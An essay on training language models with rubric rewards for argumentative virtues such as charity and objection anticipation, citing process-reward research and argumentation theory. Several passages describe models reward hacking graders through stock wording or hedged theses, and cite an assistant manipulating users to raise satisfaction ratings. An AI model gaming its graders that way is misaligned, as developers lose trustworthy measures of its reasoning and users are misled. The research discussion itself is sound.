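# Rewarding argumentative virtues such as charity and objection anticipation

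## Why reward how an argument is made

An argumentative virtue is a stable habit of arguing well, such as stating an opponent's view fairly before attacking it. Philosophy teachers mark essays partly for such habits. Some researchers now want to train language models in a similar way. When a question has no agreed answer, they would reward a model for the quality of its argument and not for its conclusion.

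The difficulty comes from how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to the same question, a procedure gives each answer a numerical score (the reward), and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a school arithmetic problem, the procedure can be a short program that compares the model's last line with the correct number. This is an outcome reward, a reward for reaching the right answer, and it works only where someone has an answer key.

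Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that brings about the most well-being overall. Philosophers have disputed this for more than two centuries, and there is no answer key for whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. A developer could reward essays that conclude in favour of utilitarianism, but the model would then learn the developer's opinion. Rewarding the majority view among philosophers would teach it to defer to that majority.

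Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if, roughly, we have no realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method for finding it, but can still make progress by debating arguments. Their main examples are ethics, free will and consciousness. They count the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an ordinary mathematical question even though it is very hard. Many subjects include both mathematical and conceptual questions. In voting theory, for example, a proof can settle whether a set of axioms contradicts itself, but which properties a voting system should have is a conceptual question. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects AIs to face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them, and a model trained only on questions with known answers would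 have no relevant training for these.

### Virtues, rubrics and graders

Without an answer key, a grader can reward four virtues instead. A text has a clear thesis when a reader can say in a sentence what it claims. Charity means presenting another person's argument in the strongest version that is still plausibly theirs. Objection anticipation means raising and answering the serious objections to one's own claim before an opponent does. A precise distinction separates two things when confusing them would make the argument go wrong.

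All four are familiar from the advice philosophers give students. Kagan (2021), in *How to Write a Philosophy Paper*, complains of papers that leave the reader guessing at the author's position, since he wants to spend his time judging how well the author defends it. Pryor, in *Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper*, tells students who find a philosopher's view obviously crazy to look for the reasonable position the philosopher could have had in mind, and to argue against that. He also uses a short argument to show why distinctions matter: a fetus is a person, it is wrong to kill a person, therefore it is wrong to kill a fetus. On some meanings of "person" the first premise is obvious and the second is controversial, while on others the second is more plausible and the first is quite unclear. Pryor thinks the argument is worth very little until the author picks a meaning.

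To reward a habit, a trainer needs a way to score it in one text after another. Trainers usually use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, typically weighted. The grader is the person or language model that applies it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a method in which the grader scores a response on each criterion and the weighted sum of the scores becomes the reward. Shan and Shao see three advantages over the older method, in which a model learns human preferences and returns only a number. Developers can read the criteria to see why a response got its score, and they can change what earns a reward by rewriting the list. A system can also write and refine its own rubrics as the model improves, so the model can keep improving without outside supervision.

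There are two kinds of grading criteria. A presence criterion, such as "the essay mentions an objection", is met when the text contains a certain element. A quality criterion, such as "the objection would trouble a reader who had so far accepted the thesis", scores how well that element works. A grader has to understand the argument to apply a quality criterion, whereas anyone can check a presence criterion almost at a glance.

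### What mathematics taught about rewarding the process

A rubric for the four virtues rewards process, meaning how a writer reaches or defends a conclusion. Researchers first compared process and outcome feedback in detail on mathematics, where they could check the results of both.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared models trained in different ways on school word problems. One model learned to imitate complete worked solutions. Another saw five examples and then received feedback only on its final answers. The two got nearly the same share of answers wrong, 22.3% and 23.5%. But when people checked the steps in solutions with correct answers, they found at least one faulty step in 11.4% of those from the first model and 19.8% of those from the second. These figures are noisy, and the ranges around them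 overlap, because the annotators often disagreed on what counted as a mistake. The team found the same pattern in other pairs of models.

In one of their examples, which they picked for its bad reasoning, the model must work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. It correctly calculates six masks a day, then writes that there are "2 days in a day" and multiplies by two to get 12, the right answer. An outcome reward gives this solution full credit.

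Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, took the comparison to harder problems at OpenAI. Human labellers marked each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and about 800,000 of these labels went into a process reward model, a second model that predicts whether a step is correct. For comparison the team trained an outcome reward model, which learned only whether whole solutions ended in the right answer. Each reward model then picked the best of many candidate solutions to problems it had not seen. On recent American school examinations and mathematics competitions the process model's picks were correct 72.9% of the time and the outcome model's 63.8%. The two had learned from different data, so the team also ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of label varied, and step labels won at every size of dataset. (The labels there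 came from the large process model, since human ones cost too much.)

Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The experiment therefore could not show how a model behaves when it is trained to satisfy a process grader. They also say it is unknown how far the result extends beyond mathematics.

### When nobody can mark a step true or false

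Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists and process feedback elsewhere. Philosophy has no such measure, so the rule favors process feedback there. But much of the process feedback in the mathematical experiments still relied on an answer key.

The DeepMind annotators had a correct reference solution in front of them while they looked for the first major mistake. One test of a major mistake was whether the model would have to undo the step to reach the correct solution. The OpenAI labellers could see the correct final answer, which also helped decide which solutions they saw. The team mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the reward model must have missed an error in each one. Both teams also used the correct answers to score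 the finished systems.

An essay on utilitarianism has none of these supports. Suppose a model writes that pushing one man in front of a trolley to save five is wrong, and that consequences therefore cannot be all that matters. A grader can check whether the second claim follows from the first, whether "wrong" keeps the same meaning throughout, and whether the essay considers how a utilitarian would reply, but she cannot look up whether pushing the man is wrong. She will be judging how good each step is, which leaves more room for taste and error than judging whether it is correct.

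*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when AI agents carry out tasks through a series of actions, the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, so researchers estimate it from how the whole attempt turned out. A philosophical essay has no later result that could be used this way. The same paper points out that a process reward model is itself a learned judge, which a model in training can game just as it can game a learned judge of outcomes.

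Mathematics was also a favorable case because wrong steps seldom lead to right answers, so rewarding answers improves the steps to some degree. Uesato and colleagues expect good outcomes to be a less reliable sign of sound steps in other fields. They give the example of an assistant that manipulates its users to raise the satisfaction they report.

Process rewards in philosophy might be unnecessary if models could learn to reason well from checkable subjects alone. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research group Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan of this sort that he credits to Carl Shulman. Developers would build several very capable AIs that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the AIs in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the best performer the philosophical questions. Bentham's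 Bulldog calls this arguably the most promising plan, but concedes that good reasoning in philosophy may differ from good reasoning in checkable subjects. There is a little evidence that the skill may not carry over. When Cooper and colleagues tested models of 2025 as judges of philosophical critiques, letting a model reason at length before it answered made little difference, sometimes improving results and sometimes worsening them. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it does not carry over. Their guess concerns one task and one generation of models, but it gives some reason to train on philosophical argument directly.

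### Are arguments easier to judge than conclusions?

Rewarding how an argument is made makes sense only if a grader can judge arguments. Cooper and colleagues claim that on philosophical issues, arguments are easier to evaluate (less contentious and less subjective) than bottom-line conclusions. They add that evaluation is easier still when the grader sees an argument in its context, and sometimes when she scores a single aspect of it.

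They illustrate this with Alice, who proposes utilitarianism, and Bob, who could reply in two ways. He could say that our moral intuitions about cases like the trolley problem seem to depend on more than consequences, or that the theory runs into trouble when the amount of well-being is infinite. Readers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on much about these replies. Both are sensible if Alice has not dealt with them. The infinity objection becomes nearly irrelevant if she has restricted her claim to finite cases. The intuition objection is more central to the theory, but it will always rest on an appeal to intuition, while Bob could make the infinity objection very hard to dispute.

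Critiques that reach the same conclusion can differ greatly in quality, as an item from their dataset shows. The item presents an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Two critiques open with the same sentence, accepting that the argument is valid but denying that it bridges the gap. One critique then places the "ought" in the first premise, which is a mistake because that premise only reports what someone believes. The other places it in the second premise, since calling all of Dahlia's beliefs true implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. On a scale from 0 to 1, three raters gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the sound one 0.95, 1 and 1.

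Cooper and colleagues admit that the thesis is hard to justify in theory, but they offer observations in its favour. Few of the big debates in philosophy have been settled, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. They also had four raters score 52 critiques without seeing each other's marks, and two more score part of the set. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, with instructions to change a score only for reasons related to the critique itself. In the vast majority of cases where they had initially disagreed widely, no two raters ended up more than 0.3 apart. In one case, raters agreed closely on the strength of a critique although they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct.

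That test is the most direct support for the thesis, but it is a single case. The raters were colleagues on the project or close to it, and their closest agreement came after long discussion, which a grader in a training run will not have. The test also didn't measure how much the same people would have disagreed about conclusions, so it is better evidence that people can judge how an argument is made than that this is easier than judging its conclusion. Raters' views about conclusions also affected their ratings. When a text rests entirely on the claim that God exists and a critique denies it, scoring the critique amounts to a verdict on whether God exists. Examples that work by provoking an intuition raised a similar problem, because raters' intuitions and conclusions tend to go together. The team found both problems much smaller than differences over what a text meant, though they acknowledge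 that other raters might have produced a different result.

Philosophy teachers commonly mark essays this way. The blog post *【重要】如何写哲学论文 Guidelines on Writing a Philosophy Paper* (2024) reproduces Pryor's grading criteria, which are understanding of the issues, the quality of the arguments, and clear, organised writing. Pryor adds, "We do not judge your paper by whether we agree with its conclusion."

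A teacher can reward good argument whatever the conclusion, since the aim is to train the student. Someone who wants an AI's help in finding out whether utilitarianism is true needs more, because a well-made argument can have a false conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog wants philosophers to grade AIs on competence and not on agreement, but he acknowledges that the ideal Kantian, who puts duties ahead of consequences, may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. A process reward would then score both equally, though at most one of them is right. He answers that enough competence in biology lets a person see that the theory of evolution is true, and that philosophy may work the same way. But biologists had fossils and experiments to correct them, and process rewards are attractive in philosophy because it lacks such checks. His other answer is stronger: people do seem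 to know some philosophical things that they couldn't have learned from a formal test of consistency, so whatever gave them that knowledge might work for AIs as well. Elsewhere in the post he allows that careful reflection might only make a thinker's beliefs more coherent without correcting wrong starting points. If so, a reward for good argument would still produce arguments that readers can inspect and attack, but it would give them no extra reason to believe the conclusions.

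The other worry is that a model can learn the form as a template, a fixed verbal pattern that satisfies a criterion regardless of the subject. To help students make their structure obvious, Pryor prints a skeleton for a paper: the writer will argue for Q, there are three reasons to believe Q, the strongest objection is such and such, and the objection fails for the following reason. This is good advice, but the skeleton fits any Q, much as the five-paragraph essay fits any topic. Pryor warns his students not to throw in a "therefore" to make their reasoning sound better than it is, but reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the score. Raising the score without raising the quality it stands for is reward hacking, and Shan and Shao list reward hacking through wording among the field's open problems. The two critiques of Aunt Dahlia share their first sentence, including the concession,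 so a presence criterion that looked for a concession followed by an objection would reward both. Only a grader who follows the argument would reward just the sound one, and nobody can assume that the grader will still tell them apart after a model has made thousands of attempts to find wording that works.

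## Defining the four virtues so that a grader can check them

A grader who can follow an argument still has to know what to look for in it. Philosophers and argumentation theorists, who study how people argue in ordinary language, have written about all four virtues, though mostly with human arguers in mind. Gascón, in *Virtue and arguers*, thinks a theory of argumentative virtue should describe people's traits and not appraise arguments. A grader sees only a text, so she has to judge each trait by the evidence for it there. She has to check for too much of a virtue as well as too little. For example, a criterion that penalises only unfairness to opponents will push a model towards flattering them.

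### Charity

The phrase "principle of charity" has two meanings. In the philosophy of language, it belongs to a theory of how we understand each other. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson asked how anyone could interpret a completely foreign language without a translator. Lewiński's *The Paradox of Charity* recounts Davidson's example of a German speaker, Kurt, who accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. A listener who assumes that Kurt is usually right about the weather can work out that the sentence means it is raining. Without that assumption, she can't tell whether his words mean something else or he is wrong about the weather. Davidson concluded that "charity is forced on us" if we want to understand other people.

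Argumentation theorists borrowed the phrase for a norm that a critic can break while still understanding every word the author wrote. Michael Scriven, who gave the classic version in 1976, told critics to look for what a sensible author would most likely have meant, even when the author's exact words are easier to refute. He thought this was fair, and also practical because an author can quickly reword a clumsy sentence and the critic then has to start again. An essay grader needs only Scriven's norm, because a model that can write a readable essay about Kant has already met Davidson's condition.

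How much charity a writer owes depends on what the charity is for. According to Stevens's *Charity for Moral Reasons?* (2021), Jonathan Adler holds that people who want the truth will find the strongest reasons sooner if they read each other charitably. Stevens adds a moral reason. Anyone who starts an argument with another person at least pretends to weigh that person's reasons, and the pretence is humiliating if he makes no effort to understand them. It can also do harm, for instance when a group lets someone take part in a decision but doesn't try to understand what she says. Stevens therefore wants arguers to assume that the other person has reasons, given how the world looks to her, and that her way of seeing it has some merit.

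Lewiński is more sceptical because he treats an argument as a contest that tests a claim. A critic should start with whatever is easiest to refute, as a chess player attacks the weakest point in the opponent's position. If the critic politely overlooks a bad premise, a bad claim may survive the test. On this view, arguers only have to avoid implausible readings.

Stevens concedes much of this for contests between people who argue about equally well and care somewhat more about the truth than about winning, but an essay is seldom that kind of contest. A writer who discusses Kant writes both sides, and Kant can't correct a bad paraphrase, so Lewiński's case for the easy objection has little force there. Stevens's moral case doesn't fully apply to essays either, since she limits it to live exchanges and leaves aside a reader who is working out what Hume meant. Adler's reason does apply. A developer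 who wants help with open questions wants to know how a view fares at its best, and should ask for as much charity as that takes.

Daniel Dennett gives rules for criticism that he credits to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Before objecting, a critic should restate the other person's position so well that she would thank him for it, list the points on which they agree, and mention anything he has learned from her. The restatement makes a good quality criterion because a grader can ask whether, for example, a committed Kantian would accept it as her view. The other steps are easier to satisfy with stock phrases, such as thanking Kant for his insights.

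A grader also has to decide what it means to present a view at its strongest. Lewiński considers someone who says, "I wouldn't go out with him, because mathematicians are so boring." Adler would take the strongest reading to be the boldest, that all mathematicians are boring, because it can be tested more severely. Lewiński prefers the reading the speaker could most easily defend, probably that some mathematicians are boring.

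An easily defended premise can still leave an argument weak. "Don't trust him, he's a liar" is easy to defend if a liar is anyone who has ever lied, but then it gives hardly any reason for distrust. If "liar" means a habitual liar, the premise is harder to prove but gives a much stronger reason. A grader should therefore ask whether the writer has chosen the reading that makes the opponent's whole argument strongest, even if some of its premises need more support.

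The familiar failure of charity is the straw man, a distorted version of a view that a critic refutes in place of the real one. In an example from Aikin and Casey's *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), Philo reports that many people want the American Philosophical Association to amend its system of job interviews, which is expensive and stressful for everyone. Sophia rejects their suggestions on the grounds that completely abandoning the system would be undesirable, though nobody had suggested abandoning it. A grader who saw only Sophia's reply would find it sensible. Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, note that one can detect a misrepresentation only by knowing the correct representation. Whoever writes a charity criterion therefore has to give the grader the opponent's own words, or choose a grader who already knows them.

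Aikin and Casey call the opposite distortion, replacing a poor argument with a better one, an "iron man". They don't think this is always wrong. In one of their cases, a student named Alfredo doubts John Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people who know nothing about themselves choose principles for their society. He asks how such people could know what they would be interested in. His professor credits him with the point that our social relations make us who we are. Alfredo probably didn't mean that, but the professor's version shows him how to improve. In another case, a student responds to a lecture on Descartes with a story about cough syrup and chickens, and a professor who built a theory out of it would waste everyone's time.

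Iron-manning can also be unfair to a third person. In a 2012 television interview, Lesley Stahl correctly said that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes, and the Republican congressman Eric Cantor denied it. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that tax rates fell a long way between the start of Reagan's presidency and 1986. That claim is much easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it, and it made Stahl look mistaken.

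Aikin and Casey count improving someone's argument as fallacious if the argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful even after repair, if the repair takes time that clearer issues need, if it encourages the speaker to offer more bad arguments, or if it makes earlier critics look as though they had attacked a straw man. When a model writes about Kant, the third problem can't arise, but the fourth easily can. If an essay answers a famous objection by giving Kant a better premise without saying so, the objector seems to have misread him, and a grader who has Kant's text and the objection can see that she didn't.

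### Charity and faithful reconstruction

Some tasks, such as faithful reconstruction, require presenting an argument as it stands, gaps and errors included, so any improvement is a mistake. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a system that reconstructs arguments automatically. A language model turns a passage into a list of premises and a conclusion, a logic program checks whether the conclusion follows, and a model acting as judge checks whether the list is faithful to the passage. To measure quality, the team asked a judge to compare two reconstructions of the same passage and prefer the one closer to what the author argued, not the "more charitable" one. The judge had to give no credit for repairing the author's logic and deduct nothing for a fallacy the author had committed.

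One passage in their data contains this argument: if there were no objective moral absolutes, cultures would disagree widely about matters such as just war and punishment; they do disagree widely; therefore there are no objective moral absolutes. This has the same fault as saying that if it is snowing then it is cold, it is cold, and therefore it is snowing. Cultures might disagree for other reasons, such as some of them being mistaken, and the team's reconstruction keeps this fault in the argument.

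A charitable critic would probably recast the argument so that the absence of moral absolutes is the best explanation of the disagreement. This reading has some support, since the passage ends with the claim that a pluralistic ethics fits the evidence better than rigid absolutes. But the team had instructed a language model to plant fallacies in these passages, so the fault here is part of the argument.

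Another passage gives several substantial reasons against compulsory vaccination, then adds that Anthony Fauci has said a free society can't force people into medical procedures. The reconstruction includes Fauci's remark and the unstated premise that if he says so, governments should drop the policy. A charitable critic would leave Fauci out and answer the other reasons.

Ryu and colleagues tell the judge inside their system to prefer the strongest sensible reading of an ambiguous passage. They allow charity about what an author meant, but not about whether the author's reasoning works.

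Another example shows how easily an attempt to make an argument's logic explicit can distort the argument. The passage defends abortion on the ground that we already allow contraception, which also prevents a potential human being from developing. The system's first reconstruction included a general principle permitting anything that prevents such a being from developing. The judge rejected it because the principle would also cover abstinence and celibacy, which the passage's author clearly hadn't intended. The next attempt compared only contraception and abortion, and passed. Every step in the first version was valid, but a critic who attacked it would have been attacking a straw man.

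A reconstruction can't just copy the author's words, because on average 41% of the premises in the team's 3,175 arguments were left unstated. Ryu and colleagues allow an added premise that spells out what the author clearly took for granted, but not one that fills a gap the author never dealt with. Readers will sometimes disagree about which kind a premise is. A human expert checked a sample of the judge's choices between reconstructions and agreed with 89.5% of them. That is encouraging, but it is one expert's opinion, and someone checking a verdict may be inclined to agree with it.

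The team also tested a version of the system without the steps that look for fallacies, so it treated every argument as one that could be made valid. Excluding ties, the judge preferred the full system in 74% of comparisons on passages that contained a formal fallacy and in 56% on passages without fallacies. Some gap was to be expected because the judge's instructions forbid repairs. The result still shows a danger for charity criteria, because a system that has to turn every argument into a good one will also repair bad arguments.

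A rubric therefore has to state the writer's task. If the task is to report Kant's argument, the grader should check each claim attributed to Kant against his text. If the task is to decide whether Kant was right, she should also look for the best version of his view. A writer can do both by giving the argument as Kant gave it, pointing out the gap, and then presenting a repair as his own. Stevens similarly recommends that, in conversation, an interpreter should often offer a reading and invite the other person to correct it.

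The grader faces the same choice when she marks an essay. If she reads it charitably, she may supply a missing step without noticing and then reward the model for it. Ralph Johnson, one of Scriven's early critics, wrote, "Benefit of the doubt, si; whitewash, no!" Graders would do well to follow him. They can resolve a real ambiguity in the model's favour, but they should mark the reasoning as it stands.

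### Objection anticipation

Johnson later made objections part of his account of what an argument is. *How Critical Is The Dialectical Tier?* (2010) describes his view that a complete argument has an "illative core", the reasons for the thesis, and a "dialectical tier", in which the arguer deals with existing or possible objections and with rival positions. Thomas Aquinas wrote in something like this form seven centuries earlier, listing objections to his view, arguing for it, and then answering the objections one by one. Johnson's *Responding To Objections* (2006) traces the requirement to a common intuition that a good argument can withstand serious objections.

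That leaves open which objections an arguer must answer. Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, replies to Johnson that nobody could deal with all of them, so arguers need a way to tell which deserve an answer. She also sees a regress, because if every argument needs replies to objections, and each reply is an argument, then each reply needs replies of its own. Johnson, in *The Dialectical Tier Revisited*, quotes her description of this as "a staircase that mounts forever".

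Aikin defends the dialectical tier with the notion of a defeater, roughly a consideration that cancels an argument's support for its conclusion. If the audience knows of a defeater and the arguer doesn't answer it, she hasn't justified her conclusion to them. Aikin thinks this also answers the regress, presumably because a reply needs further defence only when something threatens to defeat it. The idea also helps graders decide which objections need answers. An objection needs one if, without it, a reader who accepts the premises would no longer have good reason to accept the conclusion.

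Suppose a writer argues that it is wrong to kill animals for food because animals can suffer and it is wrong to make a creature suffer for the sake of a taste. She could answer the common objection that people have always eaten meat, but her argument would be just as good if she ignored it. Or she could answer the objection that a farmer might kill an animal painlessly. If she ignores that one, her premises show at most that cruelty is wrong, and her conclusion about killing loses its support. A presence criterion gives equal credit for either reply, but a grader who asks what would happen to the argument without the reply gives much more credit for the one about painless killing.

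A grader should also check the reply to the objection. *Anticipating Objections as a Way of Coping With Dissensus* (Johnson, 2007) separates the question of what it takes to deal successfully with an objection from how to find objections and which to choose. The writer on meat might reply that painless killing is still killing, and killing animals is wrong, but this assumes what she set out to prove. She could say instead that killing deprives the animal of a life it would have enjoyed. This does answer the objection, and it adds a premise about the value of an animal's future, so her conclusion depends less on her original argument about suffering. A grader can look for this kind of change. Answering a serious objection usually requires the writer to add a premise, narrow the thesis or show exactly which step in the objection fails.

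Writers often choose objections they know they can beat. Aikin and Casey call one form of this the "weak man": a critic refutes the weakest of the opponent's actual arguments and suggests that he has dealt with the rest. In their example, Serenity favours local food because it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, travels less far and supports local farmers. Archer argues that the fuel saved on transport is tiny, and concludes that the whole movement is "loco". He may be right about the fuel, and he hasn't misquoted her, so a grader who only compared his paraphrase with her words would find nothing wrong. The grader also has to know what else Serenity said and, in an essay on a whole debate, what the other side's best arguments are.

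Aikin and Casey also describe a "hollow man", an opponent the writer has made up. The usual sign is a phrase such as "some say" with nobody named. A rubric can't simply penalise the phrase, because Johnson's dialectical tier includes objections that nobody has made yet, and philosophers often invent objections. Someone who invents a powerful objection to her own view shows the virtue the grader is looking for. An invented objection is a fault when it is silly and the writer uses it to suggest that the other side has nothing better.

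Even a weak objection can deserve a sentence in reply. Aikin and Casey imagine a conversation in which someone mentions a blogger's argument that if gay people may marry, nothing would stop him from marrying his box turtle. Some people do repeat such arguments, so it is reasonable to dismiss this one first, as long as nobody presents it as the best case against gay marriage.

At the other extreme, a model might raise a dozen objections and give each one sentence. Such an essay would satisfy any criterion that counted objections, but readers would be no better able to tell which ones threatened the thesis. Walton (2009), in *Anticipating objections in argumentation*, accepts that answering objections in advance is legitimate but warns that it can lead to problems and sometimes even fallacies. Govier's point also applies here, since an arguer who treats every objection as equally pressing hasn't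 picked out the ones that need a reply.

### Distinctions that change the verdict

Most distinctions a writer could draw don't help an argument, but the one between the two meanings of "charity" does. Some critics attacked the principle of charity using experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which show that people make systematic mistakes in reasoning. They asked how anyone can recognise these mistakes if the principle tells us to interpret people as rational.

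Whether the experiments matter depends on which idea of charity the critics mean. Their objection is weak against Davidson's principle, which allows for error and holds only that we can recognise errors against a background of massive agreement. It is serious against a rule that a critic must always find good reasoning in an opponent's words. Lewiński complains that putting such different ideas under one label leads to absurdities.

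This suggests a test in which the grader uses one word for both things the writer has separated and checks whether any premise, inference or conclusion changes. In the essay on meat, the difference between making an animal suffer and killing it passes, because nobody could state the objection about painless killing without it. The difference between eating meat at home and in a restaurant fails, but it might matter a great deal in an essay about food labelling. The grader therefore has to apply the test to each argument instead of working from a list of good distinctions.

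The deficiency is a word that changes its meaning partway through, like "person" in the argument about abortion that Pryor gives his students. Lewiński describes a student who defends the claim that his weekend wasn't bad by saying that "some of us" got tickets to a sold-out concert. A logician would accept "some" even if only the student got one, but his friends take it to mean at least three people. If fewer did, his defence is much weaker than it sounded.

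Excess can be plain hair-splitting, which wastes the reader's time, but it is more damaging when a writer draws a distinction only to escape an objection. Stevens thinks arguers should often be free to change their arguments in response to others, but she accepts that some do so to avoid criticism they deserve. Faced with the objection that animals can be killed painlessly, the writer on meat could announce that by "suffering" she means any loss at all, including the loss of life. The objection would then seem to fail. But readers accepted her other premise, that it is wrong to make a creature suffer for a taste, because they were thinking of pain. Under the new meaning, that premise becomes the claim that it is wrong to take an animal's life for a taste, which is close to the conclusion she was supposed to prove. When a writer introduces a distinction late, the grader should reread the earlier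 premises with the new meaning.

### A thesis that someone could deny

Govier (2000), in a review of Johnson's *Manifest Rationality*, explains Johnson's view that a conclusion needs support because it is controversial in some respect. Stevens, however, mentions Catherine Hundleby's suggestion that people can argue about an open question with no position to defend, and Aikin's reply that giving reasons for a position makes sense only if someone might disagree with it. Hundleby may well be right about discussion in general, but a grader marking a defence of a thesis has nothing to assess if nobody would dispute the thesis.

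To test a thesis, a grader can write down its denial and ask whether an informed person might believe it. Many people deny that even painlessly killing animals for food is wrong, so that thesis passes. A thesis such as "eating meat raises complex moral questions whose answers may depend on one's values" fails because it rules out too little for almost anyone to object to it.

Hedging isn't a fault in itself, though. When Alice, the utilitarian in the example from Cooper and colleagues, limits her theory to cases with a finite amount of well-being, she makes clear which cases she has given up, and a critic can still attack the theory on the others. A writer who calls her conclusion probable can explain what makes it probable and what would make it less so. A grader can check whether the hedge leaves a claim specific enough to dispute.

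Adler's preference for bold readings is useful for a writer's own thesis, even if Lewiński's is the better guide to other people's words. A writer should state her own thesis in the form that is easiest to test and her opponent's in the form that is easiest to defend, though most people are tempted to do the opposite.

Boldness becomes excessive when a writer claims more than her reasons support. The essay on meat has this fault if the writer keeps her thesis about killing when all her reasons concern suffering. A grader who looks only for a confident first sentence will reward the overclaim. The grader needs to compare the thesis with the conclusion that the premises support, for example by reconstructing the essay's argument faithfully.

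### Where the virtues conflict

Reading an opponent charitably can remove the disagreement that a clear thesis needs. Suppose a writer wants to argue that factory farming is wrong because the animals suffer, against someone who has written that there is nothing wrong with eating meat. The most defensible reading of his claim is that he means meat from animals that lived well and died without pain. But on that reading he doesn't disagree with her.

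What he wrote elsewhere may settle the matter. If he defends factory farms, the charitable reading was wrong. Govier insists that careful attention to what people said comes before any presumption that they are reasonable. If what he wrote leaves the question open, the writer should say that she may agree with him and look for someone who does defend factory farming. A rubric should give her credit for this, although the essay will be less dramatic.

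A charitable reading of one party can also be uncharitable to another, as the blogger's defence of Cantor was to Stahl. Lewiński calls this the paradox of charity. If an external judge gives a claim its most defensible reading, she may make a critic's reasonable objection look misplaced, and if she reads the critic generously, she may have to give the claim a weaker reading. He proposes that judges use charity only when nothing else settles what a passage means, and then for one side only. In constructive discussions that side is the person defending the claim, and in critical ones it is the person testing it. An essay about a dispute between two philosophers raises the same problem, so a rubric that requires the strongest reading of everyone may be impossible to satisfy. A grader can reasonably ask the writer to read both philosophers with equal care and to say when a generous reading of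 one counts against the other.

Precision can conflict with faithfulness. When a historical author used a word loosely, a writer who divides it into two exact senses has to decide which one the author meant, and the choice produces either an iron man (a stronger argument than the author made) or a straw man (a weaker one). The writer would do better to show that the argument needs one sense in one place and the other in another, and to present the distinction as his own.

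Objection anticipation can also work against a clear thesis. Answering a serious objection often means narrowing the claim, and after several rounds little may be left. A good philosopher stops narrowing the claim while it is still worth defending, or admits that the objections succeed. But if the grader takes off marks for each serious objection left unanswered and doesn't check whether anyone could deny the thesis, a model in training may learn to score well by starting from a claim to which nobody would object.

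## What rubrics and the five-paragraph essay did to student writing

Schools rewarded students for stating a clear thesis and answering objections long before anyone trained a language model, and students soon learned which parts of the reward they could earn with little effort. The best-known result is the five-paragraph essay. Its first paragraph introduces a topic and ends with a thesis and three reasons for it. Each of the next three paragraphs develops one reason, and the last paragraph repeats the thesis and the reasons. Labaree, in *The Five-Paragraph Fetish*, calls the form "chillingly familiar" to anyone who has attended an American high school.

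He quotes a parody that Edward White, an English professor, wrote after grading hundreds of Advanced Placement (AP) essays in the summer of 2007. AP is a programme of college-level courses and exams for high-school students. White's imaginary student loves the five-paragraph essay because it works for any question. Asked whether God exists, he can say yes and give three reasons, or say no and give three others. He expects a good grade either way because he assumes the grader won't weigh the arguments.

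### How the form came to pay

In LibreTexts' *The Five-Paragraph Theme Teaches “Beyond the Test”*, Bruce Bowles, who directs a university writing centre, attributes the five-paragraph essay's success to the needs of testing companies. His piece is an argument, not a study, but it has the merit of not assuming that anyone wanted bad writing.

Early large-scale tests of writing used multiple-choice questions about grammar and style. Critics objected that these didn't measure writing, so testing companies had students write essays and hired people to score them. But graders disagree about essays, and a company can't easily defend a score that depends on who read the essay. Bowles gives 80% agreement between graders as the usual benchmark, and says it is hard to reach even on a six-point scale.

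Graders agree most easily about features that are easy to spot. Two graders may disagree about whether an argument for school uniforms is convincing, but they will seldom disagree about whether its first paragraph contains a thesis and three reasons. Agreement also saves money, because the company doesn't have to resolve disputes. Bowles concedes that real scoring sessions may be less mechanical than following a checklist, but he thinks the incentive still favors features that are easy to spot.

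Graders are also in a hurry. According to Neal's *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses* (2025), 3,121 graders scored the AP English Language exams of 617,689 students in 2025. Each student writes three essays, which makes nearly 600 essays per grader if one grader scores each essay. A grader with that many to read will be glad of a thesis that is always in the same place. Students are short of time too. The College Board, which runs the exam, allows them two hours and fifteen minutes to read the questions and write all three essays (*AP English Language and Composition*). A student who already knows what each paragraph is for can start writing at once.

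When school funding, teachers' bonuses or college places depend on exam scores, teachers begin to teach what the graders look for, including the essay's form. This effect is known as washback. Bowles cites a survey by Lisa Scherff and Carolyn Piazza of students at four Florida high schools, whose classes concentrated on persuasive and expository essays in the ninth and tenth grades, when they sat the state writing test. Washback would explain that timing, though the survey can't rule out other reasons.

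Writing researchers Chris Anson and Les Perelman found that students could raise their scores on such tests by following a few rules. As Bowles summarises them, students should use the five-paragraph structure, write more, use long words whether or not they fit, and supply plenty of examples and details whether or not they are relevant or true. One student whom Perelman coached wrote that the main cause of the Great Depression was American competition with Communist Russia. He admitted he had made this up because he couldn't remember the details. Bowles says that companies train graders to ignore factual accuracy.

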